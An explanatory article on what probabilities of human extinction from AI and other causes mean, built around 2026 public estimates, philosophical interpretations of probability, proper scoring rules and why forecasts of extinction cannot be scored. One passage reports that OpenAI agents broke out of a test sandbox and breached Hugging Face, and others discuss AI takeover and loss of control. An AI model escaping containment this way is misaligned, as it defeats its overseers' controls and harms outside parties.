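# Probabilities of human extinction: what they can mean and how they can be tested

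## Probabilities of extinction and how forecasts are normally scored

A probability of human extinction expresses how likely someone thinks it is that every human being will die, usually within a stated period. Scholars and forecasters have published such probabilities for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes, and in recent years especially for artificial intelligence (AI). In weather forecasting, insurance and sport, anyone can compare probabilities with what later happens. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true, so researchers have looked for other ways to test these forecasts.

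The subject reached a wide audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. The team studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Hubinger on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The worry concerned future systems able to improve themselves. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low.

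Coxon's post passed 150 million views. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, described researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backing the warning while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder or as fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported this alongside critics' questions about what the companies stood to gain. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read the posts as an admission that a company was building what it believed to be a weapon of mass destruction.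 The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, criticized the figure itself, which in Gold's view was not based on any data or model.

### What "doom" refers to

People who work on AI call numbers like Hubinger's p(doom). By "doom", some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The public figures' estimates that Scribner collected range from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk's figure is around 20%. The speakers have not all answered the same question, so their estimates can't be ranked on a single scale from pessimistic to optimistic.

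Humans could lose control of AI without going extinct, and could go extinct without losing control of it. An AI system could seize power permanently and leave people alive, so a high probability of losing control is compatible with a much lower probability of extinction. In principle, a group of people could also use an obedient AI to design a disease that kills everyone. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's who was writing in a personal capacity, according to Fortune (2026), wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Adding those outcomes makes the event much wider than the one Hubinger put at 10%.

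The probability that something happens by a given date can only stay the same or rise as the date gets later. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in about 2080 can, without contradicting themselves, give extinction a 1% chance by 2036 and a 40% chance with no deadline.

A probability of doom may also depend on what the speaker assumes about the future of AI. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, said in a Toronto lecture that November that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and as easily as they could (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). This probability is conditional on an assumption that may turn out to be false. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster has to multiply it by the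 probability of the assumption, then add the probability that the assumption is false and the catastrophe happens anyway. Suppose a person gives doom a 40% chance if companies build superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) by 2040, gives that achievement a 25% chance, and sees no AI risk otherwise. Their unconditional probability is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. That person could honestly answer "40%" or "10%" to a journalist who asks for a p(doom).

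A forecast's probability also depends on which causes it includes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) quoted forecasts from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The forecast probability was less than 5% for AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050, and 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by the same year. Anyone who quoted only the 8.5% in an argument about AI would also be counting nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

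Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates show how two people can state different numbers without disagreeing. A footnote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Hubinger put the chance that all humans would die within ten years at more than 10%. Suppose someone believes that loss of control has a 15% chance of happening within three years and a 25% chance within ten, and that in half of the ten-year cases everyone dies within the ten years. Their probability of extinction within ten years is 12.5%, so they can agree with both estimates.

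A change in one speaker's numbers is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the November lecture, Christiano also gave a chance of "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI would stop members of the audience from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage. Two months earlier, the one-year figure had been 4%. The November event is wider, since collateral damage can fall well short of a permanent loss of control. But Christiano may also have grown more worried. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a passage of the lecture in which Christiano called the past three to six months in the field extremely alarming. A listener cannot tell from the two figures alone how much of the rise comes from the wording and how much from a change of mind.

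### Credence, resolution and calibration

All of these numbers are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Christiano described the 4% and 15% as a way of stating subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has given a range of 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess, as Scribner noted. Axios observed that 10% may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the odds of a crash.

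Bayesian epistemology is the study of how credences ought to behave. An observer starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of the population and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have the disease as for people who don't. Before the test, the odds that a random person is ill are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 999, and the credence rises to about 1%. This procedure determines how to revise the starting probability, but not what it should be. For the disease, doctors get the starting probability by counting patients.

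Testing credences against the world requires questions that resolve, meaning that they are eventually settled and the forecasts can be scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent much of his career measuring the accuracy of experts, found that many of them speak too vaguely for this. Harford gives the example of a forecaster who says a country may soon face a currency crisis without defining "crisis" or "soon". Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's sentence meets this standard better than most, since it specifies an outcome, a cause and a period. But scoring requires a single number, and "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%.

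Once enough questions have resolved, a scorer can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. One dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so judging calibration takes a long series of forecasts. Weather services have such a series. Neyman cites a finding that physics-based weather models do worse beyond ten days than simple historical averages. Meteorologists could establish this only because they could compare both with the weather that followed.

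Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anybody decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on half the days and 0% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the first group and none of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but knows much more about when it will rain. To reward that knowledge, a scorer has to grade each forecast against its outcome.

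### Scores that reward honesty

Let *q* be the probability that a forecaster states, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common scores are

- Brier score: (*q* − *x*)²
- logarithmic score: −ln *q* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better. A Brier score is between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% averages a Brier score of 0.21, and the better-informed colleague averages 0.12.

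The more important property of both scores is that they are proper. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true credence. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and is wondering what to announce. With probability 0.7 it rains and the Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)². With probability 0.3 it stays dry and the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

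0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right is zero when *q* is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so reporting any other value makes the expected score worse. The remaining 0.21 reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather and does not depend on the reported forecast. For a general credence *p*, the same algebra gives an expected score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

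Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, it would be 1 − *q* if it rains and *q* if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This falls steadily as the stated probability *q* rises, so the forecaster does best by announcing 100%.

| Announced chance of rain (true credence 70%) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected linear penalty |
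|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

For credences below one half, the linear rule encourages forecasters to exaggerate toward zero instead. Somebody who believes that an event has a 10% chance and announces a probability of *q* expects a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which is smallest when *q* is zero. A badly chosen score can thus lead a forecaster who is worried about a risk to report that there is none.

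### Late answers, missing scorers and unobservable outcomes

The argument for proper scores weighs the score a forecaster would get if it rains against the score if it stays dry, and assumes that someone will give the score in either case. That assumption can fail in quite different ways for questions about the far future or human extinction.

Some questions, such as whether AI will have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, can be scored, but only after a long wait. Some of the forecasters will have died by then, but even after such a catastrophe nine in ten people would be alive, and an institution that kept its records could still compute the scores and pay the winners or their heirs. The difficulty is that few people will work hard today for a reward a quarter of a century away.

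Other questions have no observable answer. If governments slow the development of AI, nobody will see whether the fastest route would have ended in the takeover that Christiano likened to a coin flip. Observation also can't confirm that a loss of control is "permanent" or "irreversible", because people who have been without control for fifty years might still regain it later. A p(doom) with no deadline can't be scored while people survive, because doom could still come later.

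Extinction by a stated date is a different case, because the question has a definite answer but nobody can be rewarded if extinction happens. If humans are alive in September 2036, anyone can look up Hubinger's forecast, treat it as 10%, and record a Brier score of 0.01. If AI has killed everyone by then, the correct score for that forecast is 0.81, and a forecast of 90% would score 0.01. Ordinary scores, bets and markets don't work for this question because no one would be left to calculate the scores or collect a reward.

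## What a probability of a one-time catastrophe can mean

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and so about what a sentence such as "There is a 10% chance that humans will be extinct by 2100" means. Depending on the account, the sentence is about how often something happens, the speaker's willingness to act, what the evidence supports, or how close the speaker comes to the truth. These accounts rarely lead to different conclusions about tomorrow's rain, but they do about extinction, because it can happen only once and leaves nobody to record it.

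### Long-run frequency

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used the city's parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), begins with Graunt because anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Graunt's probability is a frequency, the share of cases in a group that turn out a certain way. Statisticians call the group the reference class.

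The estimate "10% by 2100" doesn't refer to any obvious group of cases. There is only one human species and one twenty-first century, so the share of such centuries in which humanity died out will be either 0 or 1. The psychologist Steven Pinker concluded that because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

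A frequentist can treat human extinction as one of a wider class of events, such as the extinctions of mammal species. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. But the estimate depends on the class chosen. Humans also belong to the genus *Homo*, and every other species in it has died out. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, because anyone who gives a number to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong or as a species-level catastrophe, as Cosmos Institute observes, and the two descriptions suggest different numbers.

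Another option is to interpret the probability through the forecaster's past predictions instead of the frequency of catastrophes. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. When one of them gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because that person's past forecasts were well calibrated. On this reading, a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 would belong to a long series of 10% forecasts, most of them about elections and wars. Nobody has shown that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction.

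### Willingness to bet

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently tied probability to choice. On their account, a person has a credence of 10% in rain if they would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. To avoid a guaranteed loss, they must then put a value of 90 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If they valued the dry-weather ticket at 80 cents, they would sell the pair for 90 cents and have to pay out a dollar whatever the weather.

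De Finetti added the condition that an event has a probability only if people could settle a bet on it. The bettors must be able to state in advance which observations would win the bet and which would lose it. This condition ruled out probabilities for questions that no observation could decide, which he regarded as meaningless.

Extinction by 2100 meets half of the condition. People alive in 2101 could settle the bet against extinction, but nobody could settle it the other way. De Finetti also allowed bets that the parties call off if some condition fails, and used them to define conditional probabilities. A bet on extinction that only survivors can settle is a bet of this kind, since extinction itself calls it off. It measures the probability of extinction given that somebody survives, and that is zero for everyone. (People have still made bets on the end of the world, with the doubter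 paying in advance.)

A strict follower of de Finetti must therefore refuse to give extinction a probability. This is awkward, because the same person can give a probability to a pandemic that leaves ten people alive but not to one that leaves nobody, even if the virus is the same. A more lenient follower could accept a bet that an imaginary observer on Mars could settle. Extinction would then have a probability, but so would almost any claim for which we can imagine a witness, so requiring that a bet can be settled would exclude very little.

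Ramsey's version is more flexible. He used "bet" broadly enough that a person who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and he thought money a poor measure because some people dislike gambling. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his earlier psychological reading of credence with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

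A choice made today can reveal someone's credence in extinction. Suppose a minister can fund only one of two projects. One would prevent any extinction by AI this century. The other would deflect an asteroid to which astronomers give a 10% chance of striking Earth and killing everyone. If the minister finds the two equally valuable, their credence in extinction by AI this century is about 10%. Unlike a bet on extinction, this method doesn't require anyone to collect a payment after the disaster. But real budget decisions seldom involve such clean comparisons, and a minister answering a hypothetical question has little reason to think hard.

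On either version, the 10% describes the person who holds it. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% are disposed to act differently, and neither has made a mistake as long as each person's credences are consistent with one another. Cosmos Institute's main complaint is that if internal consistency is the only requirement, the number "can't be wrong about the world".

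### Support from the evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) defined probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence. In his notation, *a*/*h* = α means that knowing *h* justifies believing *a* to degree α. He compared probability to distance, because a claim is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a town is three miles away only from some starting point. A claim of "10% by 2100" is therefore incomplete without "given what I know", and two people with different evidence can be right to give different numbers. If they have the same evidence, Keynes held that logic fixes the correct degree of belief, so someone who feels more or less confident than that is mistaken.

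In the September dispute, for example, Prassas (2026), in *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain*, identified two main pieces of evidence that had persuaded Coxon that Hubinger's estimate was about right. OpenAI agents had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had published a machine-generated proof concerning a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Prassas thought that both supported the conclusion only weakly, because the breach did relatively little damage and the human mathematician who had solved another problem on the same list had shown no inclination to kill people. On the betting account, Coxon and Prassas differ only in how they are disposed to bet, but on Keynes's account at least one of them has misjudged what the evidence supports.

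Keynes had no procedure for making these judgments. He accepted that they depend at some point on intuition, but denied that this made them arbitrary. Ramsey objected that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that nobody else could either.

Keynes also believed that evidence sometimes doesn't support a number. Prassas quotes a 1937 essay in which Keynes contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. About the last three, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Roulette has a fixed set of outcomes, but nobody can list all the ways a new technology might develop. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. A follower of Keynes may have to say that the evidence on extinction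 supports no particular figure, whether 10% or 0.1%.

### Accuracy without an observer

The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew treat a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The Brier score then measures how far the estimate is from the truth, and it has a correct value even if nobody is alive to calculate it. This account requires only that the claim be true or false, and Keynes had already said that every proposition is one or the other.

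Accuracy is also a reason for consistent credences, and it doesn't involve losing money. Someone who gives extinction 15% and survival 85% will have a smaller total squared error, whether or not extinction happens, than someone who gives them 10% and 80%.

| Credence in extinction and in survival | Total squared error if humans die out | Total squared error if humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 80% | 1.450 | 0.050 |
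| 15% and 85% | 1.445 | 0.045 |

The second person is closer to the truth in both cases. De Finetti proved the general result for squared error: for any credences that break the rules of probability, some that obey them are closer to the truth whatever happens. He treated the error as a penalty that somebody would pay. In 1998 Joyce removed the penalty and extended the argument to other measures of distance from the truth.

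This partly answers the Cosmos Institute essay, which asks what outcome would prove a p(doom) of 30% mistaken. No outcome would, but the same is true of a single rain forecast. The 30% can still be wrong about the world, because it can be further from the truth than somebody else's 1%.

Supporters of the accuracy view have to accept that some forecasts have a score that nobody will ever know. They also get little help in choosing a number, since a forecast of 10% extinction and 90% survival passes the consistency test, and so does one of 0.1% and 99.9%. De Finetti's strict followers avoid unknowable scores, but they can't call one forecast of extinction better than another. That seems the worse problem, because a government that asks two advisers about extinction wants the answer nearer the truth, whether or not anyone can check it afterwards.

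### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

A probability can have a clear meaning and still be a poor basis for policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case that this is true of p(doom) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models because of a forecast, it owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and the forecaster has to supply it. The essay considers three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic.

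Induction relies on past cases. Car insurers have many, and although choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, that is accurate enough for their business. Comparable cases are harder to find in politics. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

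Deduction relies on a model, and asteroids are one of the few existential risks with a good one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often much larger objects hit. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, indicate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to destroy agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable model. Some have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain uses. That assumption is far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

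Without past cases or a model, a forecaster has only personal judgment. In the large extinction tournament of 2022, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters, and the participants gave speculation and no quantitative models in their written reasons. Shendruk (2026) drew on this argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math* when Hubinger's post spread, and called the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk thought readers were trusting Hubinger's reputation because there was no method to trust.

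Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot stand in for an explanation. If a forecaster who is excellent at elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always announces it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by about 0.0000003, while scores on individual questions typically vary by about 0.3. They calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic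 score.

That conclusion is too strong because it depends on the mixture of questions, and a tester could ask only about rare events. If the rival gives a 1% probability to each of 500 events that actually have a one-in-a-million chance, the rival should expect about five to occur, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were correct, the probability that none of the 500 occurred would be below 1%. A few hundred questions could therefore show that the rival generally exaggerates the chances of rare events. They would not show that the rival exaggerates the chance of extinction by AI unless it resembles the other rare events, and the objection about reference classes applies to that comparison too.

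### Replies to the argument

Defenders of these estimates can answer that choosing a reference class always takes judgment, even in car insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, calling the difference "a matter of degree, not kind", and they largely agree with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. This answers the objection that p(doom) is meaningless for lack of a reference class, but it is a much weaker reply to the objection that p(doom) is unreliable. A policymaker can work with an estimate that shifts by 20% depending on the class chosen, but has little to go on if it shifts from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

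Another reply is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to give a number. Say that a pause in AI development would cost the equivalent of 2 million lives through delayed medicine, and would halve the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people. If *p* is the probability of extinction without the pause, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

*p* × 0.5 × 8.2 billion > 2 million

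or when *p* is above about 0.05%. A government that rejects the pause acts as if the probability were lower than that, whether or not it has ever written a number down. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. If nobody can forecast the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase it, as the essay maintains.

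The arithmetic is right, but it gives a threshold rather than an estimate. It also assumes that the government decides by expected lives saved. If a government rejected the pause because it thought it had no right to impose one, we could infer nothing about *p* from its decision. Cosmos Institute notes that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap and reversible steps, and set limits on observable harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

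This advice is sensible for cheap measures, but it rules out expensive ones in advance, since an expensive precaution against a negligible risk is never worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That view of what a democracy owes its citizens may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the probability is low.

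A more modest defense is that even a rough number can guide action. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point, as in a fall from 10% to 9.9%. The eight million depends on how much the mathematicians can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured either, and is the same whether the risk starts at 10% or 2%. But the starting level limits how large the reduction can be. If the risk is only 0.01%, it can't fall by a tenth of a percentage point, and removing it completely would save 820,000 expected lives.

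So an order-of-magnitude estimate can be enough to rule some plans in or out. The same reasoning becomes dangerous when probabilities are very small. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction still amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, and also counting all the people who might otherwise live in the future can make almost any probability look decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. Rough numbers are safest to use when a plan would be worthwhile at every plausible estimate.

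Even critics of these probabilities find them useful for comparison. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which implies a limit near 0.015%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, compared Alexander's estimate, between one in five and one in three, with the lower probability that Marco Rubio will win the 2028 Republican nomination. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but the Rubio figure is a prediction-market price on a question that will resolve in 2028, and Alexander gave no date.

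An accurate estimate can also be of little use. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers whose strategists carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether that demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. A government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10% would still not know whether to guard biology laboratories or slow down the training of AI models.

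### Two people who both say 10%

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Keynes called this amount of evidence the weight of an argument, and illustrated it with two urns. The first contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and the second contains them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the first answer is based on more evidence. If someone draws a white ball and puts it back, the probability of white on the next draw is still one half for the first urn, but rises to two thirds for the second if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

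Now take two people who both give extinction by 2100 a 10% chance. One has studied AI for twenty years. The other, a newcomer, has no idea whether advanced AI is dangerous, and splits their belief evenly between a world in which the risk is 1% and a world in which it is 19%. A laboratory then publishes a worrying experiment whose result is four times as likely in the dangerous world. The newcomer's credence in the dangerous world rises from 50% to 80%, and their probability of extinction becomes

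0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 1% = 15.4%

The veteran knew of a dozen similar experiments and had already allowed for them, so their answer stays at about 10%.

New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight, giving us what Keynes called "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He insisted that an argument with more weight is not more likely to be right, because each probability correctly states what its own evidence supports. He also thought that people can compare weights only in some cases. The clearest is when one body of evidence includes all of the other and more, as the veteran's includes the newcomer's. An AI engineer and a historian of war might each know a great deal that the other doesn't, and then there may be no answer to whose 10% has more weight.

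Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance. It does suggest when to keep investigating, since a month of reading before deciding would help the newcomer a lot and the veteran very little. But Keynes could find no principle for when to stop, and if the danger is real, there may be little time to look for more evidence. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he returned to the idea in his *General Theory* (1936), and quotes his warning there against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters, by which he did not mean very improbable ones.

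### Intervals and how to score them

The two people could show the difference between them by stating ranges. The veteran might say "8% to 12%" and the newcomer "1% to 19%". A range also avoids the arbitrary choice of a single number. Someone who thinks that the probability is between 0.01% and 10%, and treats each factor of ten in between as equally likely, has a median estimate of about 0.3% and a mean of about 1.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that proper scoring rules reward reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to what people intend by their "true belief". Someone with no view about how to weigh the factors of ten can't calculate either figure and can give only the range.

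Ranges are much harder to score than single numbers. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, represent a forecaster's belief as a set of probabilities. They proved that no scoring rule based only on the report and the outcome can always give forecasters a strict incentive to report their ranges honestly. Their demanding condition for honesty is that the honest report must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the set, and strictly better under at least one.

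Ana believes that the chance of extinction is somewhere between 1% and 19%, and Ben believes that it is exactly 10%. The rule has to make Ana expect her range to score at least as well as the report "10%" under every probability from 1% to 19%, including 10%. It also has to make Ben, who considers only the probability of 10%, expect "10%" to score strictly better than Ana's range. These two requirements contradict each other when the probability is 10%.

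Singh and colleagues proved that under the same assumptions, even a weaker rule that merely avoids penalizing honesty must give every forecast the same score, which makes it useless. Earlier work by other researchers reached similar results, and Singh and colleagues cite its warning that attempts to score ranges can reward false precision.

The theorem assumes that Ana has no way to weigh the probabilities in her range against each other. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker who will use the forecast tell Ana how they will turn a range into a decision, for instance by acting on its midpoint, and pay her a share of what the decision earns. Ana can now compare reports, but she has no reason to reveal the range. Her midpoint is 10%, so with the midpoint rule, reporting "1% to 19%" or "10%" leads to the same decision and the same payment.

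The decision-maker can solve this by keeping the exact rule secret until Ana has reported. They announce only that they will pick a point in her range at random and act on it. If they pick the bottom, Ana wants them to act on 1%, and if they pick the top, she wants them to act on 19%. A report of "10%" would be wrong in both cases. If she is rewarded by Brier score, that report would worsen her score by about 0.003 on average, and only the honest range avoids any loss. Singh and colleagues proved that random rules of this kind make an honest report strictly better than any other, provided that every weighting of the range has some chance of being picked and that the decision-maker has a single best action for each probability. Ana must also be willing to evaluate her own prospects by whichever weighting the decision-maker picks.

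The method still requires an outcome, because the decision-maker pays Ana out of what the decision earned. If she is forecasting whether humans will go extinct by 2100, they can settle up only if humans survive.

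## Why ordinary scores, bets and markets fail for extinction

A forecaster who wants the best possible score on human extinction should give it a probability of zero, whatever they believe, because they can be scored only if it doesn't happen. More generally, forecasters gain by understating the probability of any outcome that makes it less likely they will be scored.

### The best report when a score may never come

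Suppose a forecaster has credence *p* in a catastrophe and reports *q*. If the catastrophe happens, somebody scores the forecast with probability *e*₁. If it doesn't, somebody scores it with probability *e*₀. A forecast that nobody scores costs its author nothing. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is

*p* × *e*₁ × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *e*₀ × *q*²

Raising *q* reduces the penalty after a catastrophe and increases it otherwise. The two effects balance when *p* × *e*₁ × (1 − *q*) equals (1 − *p*) × *e*₀ × *q*, so the best report is

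*q* = *p* × *e*₁ / (*p* × *e*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *e*₀)

By Bayes' theorem, this is the probability of a catastrophe given that someone scores the forecast. The same holds for every proper scoring rule, because the forecaster's report matters only in cases where the forecast is scored, and a proper rule rewards them for reporting the probability that is correct within those cases.

If forecasters are equally likely to be scored after either outcome, they do best by reporting their actual probability, *p*. But suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance, is sure of being scored if it doesn't happen, and thinks there is only a 10% chance of being scored if it does. Their best report is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%.

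| Chance of a score after a catastrophe (certain otherwise) | Best report for a credence of 20% | Best report for a credence of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

An organizer who knew that *e*₁ was 10% could fix this by multiplying every penalty after a catastrophe by ten. That might work for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, if anyone could estimate *e*₁. No multiplier is large enough for extinction, which is one reason researchers have tried scoring forecasts against other people's answers instead.

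Forecasters have little incentive to understate a risk they already think is low. Because no one is scored after extinction, someone who believes 20% and reports it expects to lose 0.032 compared with reporting zero, but someone who believes 1% expects to lose only about 0.0001. The lack of any reward for research is a bigger problem. If a forecaster studies the subject for a month and finds that their estimate should be 5% rather than 1%, reporting the new figure can only worsen their expected score.

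Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast for points, hosts jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). The question resolves on January 2, 2100, and in October 2025 it stood at 1%, with about 1,800 forecasters. Anyone playing purely for points would do best to enter the lowest number the site accepts, because nobody would be around to collect points after extinction. Most of the forecasters evidently aren't doing that, perhaps because they care about the subject, or because points in 2100 are worth little to them. But the scoring gives them no reason to report 1% rather than something lower. If they all forecast as though they were only a tenth as likely to be scored after extinction as after survival, a report of 1% would mean a credence of about 9%.

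Another Metaculus question asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. The median answer of its 71 forecasters was February 2046. These forecasts can't be scored, because the question has an answer only if humans go extinct, and then nobody would be left to score them.

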